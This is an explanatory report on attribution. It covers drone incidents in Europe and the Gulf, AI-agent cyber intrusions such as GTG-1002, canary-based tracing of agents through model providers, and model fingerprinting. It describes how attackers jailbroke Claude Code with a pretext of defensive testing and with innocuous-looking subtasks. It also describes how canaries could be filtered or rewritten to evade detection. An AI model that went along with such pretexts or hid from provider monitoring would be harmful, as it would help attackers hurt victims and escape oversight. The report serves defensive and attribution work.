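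Well-documented LUCAS parts at a hotel or airport in Kuwait would support Iran's claim but not prove it. CENTCOM has confirmed that US attack drones were flying in the region, so one could have gone astray. Shahed parts would refute the claim that LUCAS hit that site. Iran could then claim instead that its enemies had launched captured Shaheds, but captured drones are scarce, so this could explain only a few attacks.

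Iran's copy defence is also implausible as an explanation for the whole campaign, because it leaves many of the attacks unexplained. On the day of CENTCOM's denial, the United Arab Emirates said that four ballistic missiles and six drones from Iran had attacked it. Copied drones cannot explain the missiles, and radar can often trace a ballistic missile's high arc back to the launch area. The claim might still be true of a particular drone, and the country it hit could find out by letting neutral inspectors examine the parts.

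### Sightings without wreckage

Many of the drones reported over western and northern Europe from 2024 onwards left nothing to examine. In *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) looked for a pattern in the sightings instead. They compiled 144 sightings from August 2024 to February 2026, using news reports and the conflict database ACLED. They left out cases they judged to be hobby flying or spillover from the war in Ukraine. About 48 per cent of the 144 were over military sites. The monthly average rose from four to 22.5 between September and December 2025.

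Edwards and colleagues conclude that Russia "highly likely" ran a drone campaign over Europe. They are less confident that ships linked to Russia launched or recovered drones, judging this "likely". Most of these ships belong to the shadow fleet, tankers with obscure ownership that carry Russian oil while evading sanctions.

To test the idea about ships, the researchers compared the times and places of sightings with data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity and position by radio. A crew can switch AIS off or transmit a false position, so the researchers also used satellite radar, which detects metal hulls at night and through cloud. When four drones flew over an Irish navy ship off Dublin in December 2025, satellite radar images showed another ship less than 40 km away that did not appear on AIS. The researchers also drew on interviews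 with European defence and intelligence officials, although outsiders cannot check what those officials said.

In one of the study's better-supported sightings, up to 20 large drones flew in formation over the Danish port of Køge in January 2025 and disappeared over the bay. Danish police confirmed the flight, and AIS data placed the shadow-fleet tanker Arctica in the waters around Denmark.

The shipping evidence is hard to interpret because such tankers are common in these waters. ACLED (2026), which runs the conflict database, counted 632 shadow-fleet ships under EU sanctions in May 2026 and reports that many operate near suspected incidents. Suppose a tanker passes within 200 km of an airport on four nights out of five. If people there report 50 nonexistent drones on random nights, about 40 of the reports will still coincide with a tanker. The presence of ships is evidence only if they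 are nearby more often on nights with sightings than on nights without.

The choice of distance matters too, because a 400 km radius covers 16 times the area of a 100 km radius. When French officials detected five drones over the Île Longue submarine base in December 2025, the two ships that the study had linked to earlier incidents were about 350 and 370 km away, and one of them was in dock. Edwards and colleagues accept that the evidence in the French case is circumstantial.

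Some reported drones may not have existed. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and Dronewatch, a group that checks drone reports, reviewed 61 sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that in 40 cases they found no visual, radar or debris evidence of a drone. At least 14 of the sightings had innocent explanations, including hobby drones, ordinary aircraft, ships and stars. The few drones they could confirm as Russian had either left debris or come under fire from NATO aircraft.

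Edwards and colleagues reply that European radar was poor at tracking small, low-flying drones, so many real flights would also go unconfirmed. This is a fair point, but it only means that the lack of confirmation isn't evidence either way. They also suggest that a high rate of false reports is consistent with a Russian plan to create confusion. On that reasoning, both confirmed and mistaken sightings would support the theory, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

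Dronewatch's detailed rebuttal, summarised in The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe*, argues that no intercepted control signal, wreckage or video links any specific drone to any specific ship. It also says that investigators traced one sighting near the Lakenheath air base in England to an American F-15 fighter, and one in Belgium to a police helicopter. These identifications do not explain every report. Edwards and colleagues note that a public appeal about the English bases produced about 170 sightings, around half of them credible because several witnesses agreed or because the images matched no known aircraft.

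Dronewatch's technical argument is harder to answer. The Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone that Edwards and colleagues suggest as a candidate, could fly inland from a distant ship. But it is large, thermal cameras can detect its combustion engine, and it does not fly with the flashing lights that many witnesses described. Small hobby drones have such lights but could not have reached the sites from ships in the North Sea. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the operators may have used modified commercial drones to hide their origin. Recovering one might resolve the contradiction between the range and the lights.

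Searches have so far not supported the theory that ships launched the drones. German and Belgian forces searched one suspected vessel several times and found no evidence, according to European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026). Danish police said in June 2026 that none of the shadow-fleet ships they had inspected had any connection to the suspected sightings. Finding no drone does not clear a ship, because the crew could have thrown it overboard before the search. The IISS points out that sightings became rarer after European countries began to intercept suspicious ships. This is consistent with the theory, but waning public attention could have had the same effect.

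The Danish military's own review found that the reports from its forces ranged from probable commercial aircraft to confirmed drones, and that nobody had measured how much drone traffic was normal. The review did not link the drones to Russia (Burrows, 2026, *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*). President Putin said in May 2026 that Russia was not waging a sabotage campaign against Europe. The evidence makes it plausible that Russia flew some of the drones, but it does not support the study's conclusion that Russia was "highly likely" to have run a campaign on this scale. The evidence that drones were launched from tankers is weaker still.

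Burrows reports that, of the governments that confirmed sightings, only Sweden has blamed Moscow directly. In late February 2026, the Swedish navy jammed a drone in the Öresund strait, about 13 km from the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, which was visiting Malmö. The defence minister first said that the drone "probably" came from Russia, because a Russian military vessel was close by. A day later, the Swedish military confirmed that the drone had taken off from that vessel, a signals intelligence ship, according to UK Defence Journal (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he knew nothing about the incident and that it was "quite absurd" to call a drone Russian just because a Russian ship was nearby.

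Peskov's objection is a reasonable answer to the minister's first statement, and it applies equally to most of the ship sightings in the IISS study, but it does not answer the military's later statement. According to Associated Press' *Sweden says it intercepted Russian drone during visit by French aircraft carrier* (2026), a Swedish naval vessel had detected the drone taking off from the Russian ship. That observation established the launch point without any wreckage, and because the ship was an intelligence ship, it also identified the operator. Outsiders still have to trust the Swedish navy's account unless it releases the sensor recordings.

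## Tracing an AI-run intrusion to the people behind it

Investigators trace an intrusion into a computer network through records, such as the logs of the victim's computers and copies of the intruder's programs, because there is no wreckage to examine or launch to observe. They developed their methods by investigating human hackers, and several of their best clues depend on the intruder having habits, a native language and working hours.

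### How investigators trace hacking by people

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what the malware did. At the operational level, they fit these details together and ask what kind of operation it was, how much preparation it took and which earlier operations it resembles. At the strategic level, they ask who was behind it and why, which involves politics and secret intelligence. Investigators move back and forth between the levels, because a theory about the sponsor gives them technical details to check. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree that depends on time, skill and access.

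If someone broke into the computers of a port's fuel terminal, investigators might begin with the server that the malware contacted for instructions. They would ask who rented it, how the customer paid and which other attacks used it. A server that appeared in an earlier break-in links the two attacks, unless its owner rents it to many criminals. Reused malware can also link attacks. The link is strong if only one group has used the program before, although a rival may have stolen it, and very weak if anyone can download the program for free.

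The operation can also hold clues about the people behind it. Activity may follow office hours in one time zone, and spelling mistakes may suggest a native language. Payments for servers can lead to a bank or cryptocurrency exchange that has the customer's identity on record. The choice of stolen data also helps. Few people want a port's emergency plans, so their theft narrows the list of suspects more than the theft of card numbers, which almost any criminal can sell.

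Secret intelligence can settle who was behind an attack when forensic work cannot. In 2018, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched the hackers through a security camera in their building. Governments rarely publish such evidence because it would show the attackers what to fix, so outsiders have to take part of the accusation on trust.

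### Olympic Destroyer and the planted clue

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the Games' website and Wi-Fi and wiped data from computers. Security companies called it Olympic Destroyer and soon found features that resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

The closest match was with Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools add a short record of the tool versions used, known as the Rich header, to the programs they build. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to the one in malware that Lazarus had used.

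Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Microsoft released those tools. The header therefore could not belong to this program, and somebody had copied it from the Lazarus malware, most likely to put the blame on North Korea.

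This discovery removed the best evidence against North Korea without identifying anyone else. The case against Russia came largely from other evidence. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, linked servers used in the operation to earlier attacks on US election systems. Russia also had a motive, because Olympic officials had barred its team from competing under its own flag over doping. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, over this and other attacks. Russia denied involvement.

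The forger had changed a clue that was easy to change. An investigator may need only one contradiction to expose a false flag, so a convincing one needs all the clues to agree. AI could help forgers look for contradictions before an attack and investigators look for them afterwards.

### What happens to each clue when an agent does the work

Clues about personal habits lose the most value, because an agent can work another country's office hours and write in its language with almost no extra effort. Another group's deeper methods, such as how it moves through a network, are harder to copy.

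Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication, too, is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The report covers abuse of Claude, the American company's family of AI models, between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each used it to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

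Malware is less useful for linking attacks if agents keep rewriting it. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild any that was detected. Anyone can also download ready-made software for running teams of hacking agents, so unrelated attackers may use the same tools in much the same way.

Anthropic learned a good deal about the people behind two groups' automated operations. One of GTG-20006's operators spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and was also interested in drone technology. Another group, GTG-10007, ran agents that kept working while their owners were away. Anthropic found that its Chinese-speaking operators were probably in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One was interviewing for an offensive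 hacking job at a Chinese security company.

These cases are not a representative sample, because the company could not report on attackers it never noticed or those who ran open-weight models on private computers. Identifying the operators also did not fully settle whether they had a sponsor. GTG-10007 collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence, and its agents scanned foreign governments, but its members carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China.

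That mismatch shows why investigators should separate the targets people chose from those that agents merely scanned. An agent can test thousands of organisations and break into whichever has the weakest defences, so a list of victims may reveal little about motive. Investigators can learn more about motive from the victims the operators spent their own time on.

Servers and accounts still help investigators trace attackers, partly because people make mistakes. A French-speaking criminal in the same report ran an automated search for passwords across ten rented machines but exposed the address of one of his own servers. Accounts can also mislead investigators, because criminals steal API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service, and the attack then appears to come from the key's rightful owner. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on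 stolen keys. An investigator who looks no further than the account will accuse a victim in such cases, though the owner may be able to show that somebody stole the key.

Lohn raises the related problem that an attacker could take control of someone else's agent and use it as an unwitting proxy. He also expects AI to help investigators by combining clues from more sources. Attribution now often takes months or years, and public anger may have faded by then, so faster attribution would matter.

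### Why attackers may want fewer people involved

An attacker who directs an AI agent may still have people rent the agent's servers before an operation and restore them after defenders shut them down. Each time these people step in, investigators get another chance to find a payment, a connection or a careless message. An attacker who fears being identified therefore has a reason to give the agent more of the work, even in an operation the attacker wants to control.

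Setting up the infrastructure for an attack is already partly automated. GTG-20006 used automated workflows to register internet domains and set up the servers that sent its fraudulent emails, and people stepped in mainly to improve the workflows. But an agent that obtains its own servers still has to pay for them or steal them, and both leave traces. The sponsor also loses the chance to catch the agent's errors. That problem should shrink faster than the problem of traces, because better models need less checking.

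### GTG-1002: a named state and withheld evidence

Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

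A human operator entered a target. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. They approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

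Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. The estimate understates how much the campaign depended on people. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Klein thinks the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

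The company's report gives no evidence for blaming China, but Klein offered some to CyberScoop. He said the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets fitted the probable goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

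The working hours are the weakest of these clues, because office hours in China are also office hours in Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, and a forger could easily imitate them. Claude could have worked all night, though, so the campaign probably kept office hours because it needed people to start tasks and approve the next steps. Overlapping servers could be much stronger evidence, but only if nobody outside the Chinese groups had used them, and the public cannot check this without the server addresses.

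The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not disclose how it had discovered the attack, how it had identified the hackers or which organisations they had targeted. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others search their networks for the same intruder. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately with technology firms and research labs. Those recipients may be able to test the accusation. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, is more cautious than Anthropic and calls the group a "likely" China-linked actor.

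On 14 November, the day after the company published its findings, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report. He condemned "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star. Lin did not suggest that Claude had exceeded its instructions, and such a claim would have failed because people had entered the targets and approved the attacks. His objection had force because the company had kept its best evidence private. That objection did not depend on Claude's autonomy, since the company could also have withheld evidence after an attack by human hackers.

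Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, concluded that the hackers wanted people to see them. Saade reasoned that a Chinese state group could have used a private model, whereas an American provider was likely to notice the abuse. An attacker trying to frame China might also have chosen a closely watched service. But convenience is a simpler explanation, and later cases weaken both theories, because criminals, political hackers and suspected state groups all went on using Claude despite the risk of detection.

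There is strong evidence that someone deliberately used Claude to attack these organisations. Outsiders have less reason to be confident about who sponsored the attacks, and the company has not publicly named anyone who took part.

### The Taiwan attack: much evidence and no named culprit

In August 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry announced that hackers had attacked government agencies in July, using both manual work and AI agents such as OpenClaw. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the announcement followed a story in the Financial Times. The ministry said only that the attack showed clear signs of an "overseas source".

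The most detailed evidence came from Dream, an Israeli security company, which said it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace". Dream used this to reconstruct four days of activity. According to Blanchard and Satter's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the agents extracted scores of officials' passwords, stole personnel records from the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Dream would not name the government or share the data with Blanchard and Satter, but the Financial Times identified the agencies as Taiwanese.

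Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that the hacking tool's internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Simplified Chinese is standard in mainland China, but people in Singapore and Malaysia use it too. An attacker could also tell an agent to write in it. The script makes a Chinese-speaking operator more likely but is weak evidence about whether a government was involved.

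The choice of software helps even less. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a separate Chinese-speaking individual using the same agent framework to scan for weaknesses. Investigators who treated the framework as one group's signature might have mistaken two unrelated operators for one.

Taiwan's government often accuses China of hacking, so its failure to name a culprit this time is notable. It may have lacked proof or had diplomatic reasons. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to a request for comment, though Beijing had little to deny without a formal accusation.

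The two investigations started with different evidence. In the GTG-1002 case, the model provider could study the attackers' accounts and instructions. In Taiwan, Dream had the files that the agents left behind. Those files may be excellent evidence of what the agents did without showing who rented the servers or read the stolen records. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still had to choose the target and set an objective. If those instructions survive in the workspace, an identified operator would find it very hard to claim that the agents had acted on their own.

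### Decoys for agents

Investigators can also collect evidence before an attacker reaches a real victim. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to break in is suspect. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend building honeypots to attract AI agents, because defenders know very little about how such attackers behave outside laboratory tests. They want governments and charities to fund the research, and existing honeypot operators to start recording agent activity.

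The decoy first has to distinguish agents from ordinary attack programs. In an early trial, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research placed written instructions on decoy servers where an intruder would encounter them. A simple program ignores such text, while an agent may follow it, usually faster than a person could. Over about three months, the servers recorded roughly eight million attempts to break in, of which only eight looked like the work of AI agents. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that the researchers had confirmed two of the eight. These appeared to come from Hong Kong and Singapore, though the attackers may only have rented computers there. Agents have since become much more common in real attacks, so the count is out of date.

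A honeypot could help more with attribution by recording what an agent looks for. If it holds invented files on fuel contracts, naval movements and customers' bank details, an agent that takes only the naval files was probably told to find them. Investigators could also leave a false password and wait for somebody to use it elsewhere. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams after the initial break-ins. A false password might reveal such a handover, as well as a server that the agent never contacted.

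Investigators would still need to support this evidence with payments, accounts or intelligence before they could identify a sponsor. An attacker who recognises the decoy can avoid it, or have an agent take the naval files and leave notes in another country's language for investigators to find.

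## Tracing an agent to an account through the model provider

A decoy file can reveal the account behind an intruding agent, as well as what the intruder was looking for. A human hacker can read a stolen document without creating a record of it elsewhere, but an agent has to pass the text to its model before acting on it. If a model provider runs that model, the text reaches the provider's computers under a customer's account, so an investigator who can find the text there can find the account.

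### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

Suppose an agent is inside the network of the port's fuel terminal. The terminal's logs show which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. Such logs can be very detailed. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, for example, replays about 17,600 logged actions from a July 2026 break-in at the AI company. But a victim's logs do not show which account was running the model.

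The provider has the other half of the evidence, which includes the account, the operator's instructions, the text the agent sent to the model and the commands the model proposed. It cannot see the network where the agent ran those commands, so it may not know whether the target was a real port or a training exercise. The GTG-1002 hackers exploited this by telling Claude they were doing defensive tests.

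The two halves are hard to join. If the port reports only that "some agent" attacked it on Tuesday, the provider has nothing to search for among millions of sessions (a session is one continuous run of exchanges with a model). Chocron and colleagues propose creating a search term by placing a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it.

### The protocol

Their protocol has four steps:

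1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force that has already registered with the provider, puts a canary in the agent's path. At the port, this could be a file named pump-rota-K7X2Q in a folder that the agent is about to search.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it. An alert on the file can supply the time. If the investigator can talk to the agent directly, for instance by answering a scam message, the time of the reply is enough.
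3. The investigator gives the provider the canary and the time, and the provider searches only the sessions that were active around then.
4. If the provider finds a match, it can warn the customer, suspend the account or, under the appropriate legal process, give the investigator the account details.

Placing the canary is easy if the agent keeps returning to one victim or works through a list of computers in order. It is harder if investigators know only the sort of organisation the agent tends to attack. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test such cases.

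The investigator may also not know which provider to ask, but the agent's behaviour can shorten the list. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six web agents visited a site built for the study. Using the timing of requests, the connection settings and the use of mouse and keyboard, the researchers could tell the agents from one another, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy. However, three of the six were open-source frameworks, and recognising a framework that works with several providers' models does not show which provider to ask. Even a certain match with ChatGPT's agent would not show which customer was using it.

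### Canaries that survive a filter

The file name in the port example is a lexical canary, an exact string that the provider can find with an ordinary text search. Lexical canaries work well when the operator is not hiding, as when an agent has caused harm by accident. But a careful attacker can filter the text before it reaches the provider's model, deleting or rewording anything that resembles a marker.

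A semantic canary is harder to filter out because it is part of the content's meaning or style. In a conversation, it might be giving needlessly exact figures, or conceding a point and then reversing it. On a web page, it might be the kind of site, such as a local charity's or a government office's. The provider detects it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise such features.

Both kinds are most robust when they are part of something the agent needs. An agent exploring the terminal's network has to read file names to find its way around. The attacker does not know which name is the canary, so a filter that removes every suspicious name will also remove genuine ones the agent needs to navigate. A scam agent has to respond to how its victim talks, so filtering out the victim's manner of speaking makes the agent less convincing.

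Using many canaries at once makes it harder for an attacker to escape by guessing which ones are in use. In one example from the paper, investigators pick 25 canaries at random from a list of 50, and the provider reports a match if at least 18 appear in a session. An attacker who knows the list and removes eight of the 50 escapes only if all eight were in use, which has a chance of about 0.2 per cent (the paper's approximation gives 0.38 per cent). But an attacker who removes 16 escapes about 62 per cent of the time. The protection therefore depends on each removal damaging the agent's work.

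An attacker may be able to remove some canaries without hurting the agent's work much. A filter could replace each file name with an alias, such as "file 12", and translate it back whenever the agent asks for that file. A canary in a file name would then never reach the provider, and the agent would lose only the information the name gave about the file's contents. An attacker could also have an open-weight model read everything first and pass a summary to the provider's model. This might remove semantic canaries as well.

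### How well it worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on simulated conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. They imitated an attacker who adapts by adding a second AI model, the rewriter, which reworded everything before the agent's model read it. In the harder tests, they also gave the rewriter the list of possible canaries, but not the selection in use.

| Setting | Canaries required for a match | Found without a rewriter | Found with a rewriter | False matches |
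|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 of 9 | Nearly all | 92% with the list | 0.5% for each canary |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly all | 82% with the list | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 5 of 7 | All | 97%, or 84% with the list | 3.8% of sessions |

The conversation tests were the largest, with 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. The web figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which used 10,000 real pages. The hacking results come from 150 unmarked sessions and only about 30 marked ones in each condition.

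Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly in conversations until a rewriter paraphrased the messages, after which only about a fifth survived in the earlier version's tests. They did better in the hacking exercises when the agent had to read them. A filter looking for canaries missed 77 per cent of those in file names and 50 per cent of those in hidden form fields. The filter also reduced the number of exercises the agent solved from 23 of 45 to four.

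This is the paper's best evidence that evasion makes the agent perform worse, although the filter was crude. It replaced unusual strings with placeholders and could not restore the originals. The agent also ran on a small model, and a more capable one might perform better with missing information.

The evidence that removing semantic canaries lowers an attacker's success rate is much weaker. The agent solved 46 per cent of the exercises when they contained no canaries. With five semantic canaries, it solved 21 per cent without a rewriter and 25 per cent with a rewriter that had the list, a difference of one run out of 28. But the rewriter lowered the success rate when the researchers used three, six or seven canaries. Larger tests would be needed to show how much performance an attacker gives up by removing canaries.

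The amount of computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the whole archive. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for lexical canaries in up to 13,000 sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the numbered word fragments that models work with, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. A large provider would have far more sessions to search but could divide them among many machines. The researchers did not time searches for semantic canaries, which require running a classifier on every session.

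### False matches in a large search

Suppose investigators place nine semantic canaries in a conversation, and the classifier wrongly detects each one in 0.5 per cent of unrelated sessions, as in the conversation tests. There are 36 ways to choose two canaries from nine, so if the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier detects at least two in an unrelated session is about 36 × 0.005 × 0.005, or roughly one in 1,100. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

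| Canaries required, out of nine | Chance that an unrelated session matches | Expected false matches in 10,000 sessions | Expected false matches in 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 23 | 440 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,100 | 9 | 880 |
| 3 | 1 in 97,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 13 million | 0.0008 | 0.08 |

Searching 100 times as many sessions produces 100 times as many false matches, while requiring one more canary for a match cuts false matches by a factor of at least 50. But a stricter rule also misses more real matches. Against a rewriter that had the list, the provider found 92 per cent of marked conversations when it required two canaries and 47 per cent when it required four. Placing more canaries without raising the number required for a match makes false matches more common, because each added canary is another chance of an error.

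The table's figures are optimistic because the errors are probably not independent. For example, someone who gives exact figures may also like to cite authorities. Long sessions also contain more accidental matches. In the earlier version's tests on forum threads with 20 canaries, the provider had to require about 13 of them to match to bring false matches down to 1 per cent, and it then found only 73 per cent of the marked threads. The hacking exercises are the closest to the port case. At their false-match rate of 3.8 per cent, a search of 10,000 sessions would produce about 380 false matches.

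The provider's staff could rule out most of these by reading the sessions, since the right one should also contain the terminal's other files and the commands the agent ran there. The same check guards against a false flag. An attacker who spots a canary could email it to an innocent company whose AI assistant reads incoming mail, and the company's session would match too.

### When the provider cannot or will not help

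The protocol cannot trace an agent if the attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers. Chocron and colleagues argue that even skilled attackers risk using a provider to get a better model. Besides GTG-1002, they cite a lone operator who reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But as with Anthropic's own cases, the known attacks may not be representative, and attackers have less reason to take the risk as open-weight models improve.

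Some providers keep so few records that a search may not find a canary the agent read only a day earlier. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse, but approved customers can have theirs excluded. Chocron and colleagues say their protocol would also apply to two other services, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter. But Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention* states that the company does not log prompts to open models unless the user opts in, and OpenRouter has a similar policy, with some exceptions.

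Investigators could get round this by giving the provider the canary before the agent reads it, so that the provider can look for it in requests as they arrive. Automated monitoring does not necessarily require the provider to keep readable logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system for spotting signs of an attack across several conversations without access to sensitive customer data. Searching for a canary might work similarly, but investigators would have to act while the attack was under way.

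The protocol also assumes that the provider is honest and does not warn the customer. A provider based in the accused state might refuse to search, or search and falsely report that it found nothing. Investigators could test the provider by running their own agent on its model and checking whether the provider finds their canary. This would expose a careless provider, but not one that lies only to protect its own government. Even an honest report of no match is weak evidence that the attacker used a different provider, because a filter may have removed the canary.

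Each search also intrudes on privacy because it covers every customer who was active at the time. A government could misuse the method by hiding a canary in a leaked document to identify journalists whose AI assistants summarise it. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from registered bodies, keeping a record of each request for auditors, and having the provider review matches before it discloses anyone's identity. These safeguards are weakest when the government making the request also has power over the provider.

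### From the account to a person or a state

The account may belong to another victim. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an agent that takes over other people's exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The account may also belong to a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines a commercial market where resellers offer access to leading models without geographical restrictions, although the providers' terms forbid resale. If the attacker bought access there, the provider's records lead only to the reseller, who may not know the customer's name or may be unwilling to reveal it.

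If the attacker opened the account, the provider may hold a payment method, an email address and the network addresses the customer connected from. Investigators can follow these as they would for a rented server, though any of them may be false. The session may be more useful because it contains the operator's instructions, which are also evidence of intent.

Police who identify the customer can try to seize the computer that ran the agent. It may hold transcripts like those Gruber and Hilgert found on OpenClaw's disk, which can also show what work the agent delegated to other agents. The transcripts would not prove who typed the instructions or on whose behalf. If the port's investigators traced the agent to a small software company in the neighbouring state, they would have good reason to question its staff. They would need other evidence, such as a payment, an intercepted message or a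 witness, to show that the company was working for the navy.

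## Identifying the model: fingerprints, lineage tests and watermarks

Investigators who know which model carried out an attack can sometimes work out which provider to ask about the account behind it. If the attacker ran the model on a private computer, the model may be one of the few things investigators can trace.

In the port case, police might seize a computer that still contains the model's files. They might instead be able to send prompts to a suspect model without seeing its files, for example through a chatbot that the small software company offers its customers. Or they might have only the text and commands that the agent left in the terminal's network.

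| What investigators hold | What they can use | What they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model's files | Comparison of its parameters with those of known models | Which model it descends from, often even after heavy retraining |
| A suspect model they can question | Comparison of its answers, or fingerprints its developer planted | Whether it probably descends from a particular model |
| Only text and commands | Writing style and watermarks | Which model probably produced them, if there is enough text |

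Investigators with the files can also use the methods in the lower rows, because they can run the model themselves.

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour or parameters that identifies it or its descendants. Some fingerprints arise naturally during training, and developers plant others. A lineage test checks whether one model descends from another, usually through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, so an attacker who wants a specialised model will probably start from someone else's.

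### Comparing the files

A model's parameters start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models share a lineage. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements whose order in the file doesn't affect the output. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's units in the same places, while any similar units in a model with a different random start will be in unrelated places.

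The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design, which gave 210 pairs to compare. It detected all 69 related pairs, even though developers had fine-tuned one descendant of Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It correctly found no link between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

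Someone who disguises the files can defeat the exact test. A second version withstood the disguises that Zhu and colleagues tried, including retraining individual layers from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee on its rate of false matches.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, present a faster public tool that samples a small part of a model's files and compares it with 37 known base models. In a test on 15 published models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, though. A tool with a false-match rate of 2.8 per cent would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no false matches in 107 independent comparisons.

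Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so theirs gives no verdict in doubtful cases. They cite a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group accused the Chinese company Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had found a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the two models' layers. Huawei denied the accusation. People argued over the figure for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A government that bases an accusation on a lineage test should publish such a comparison from the start.

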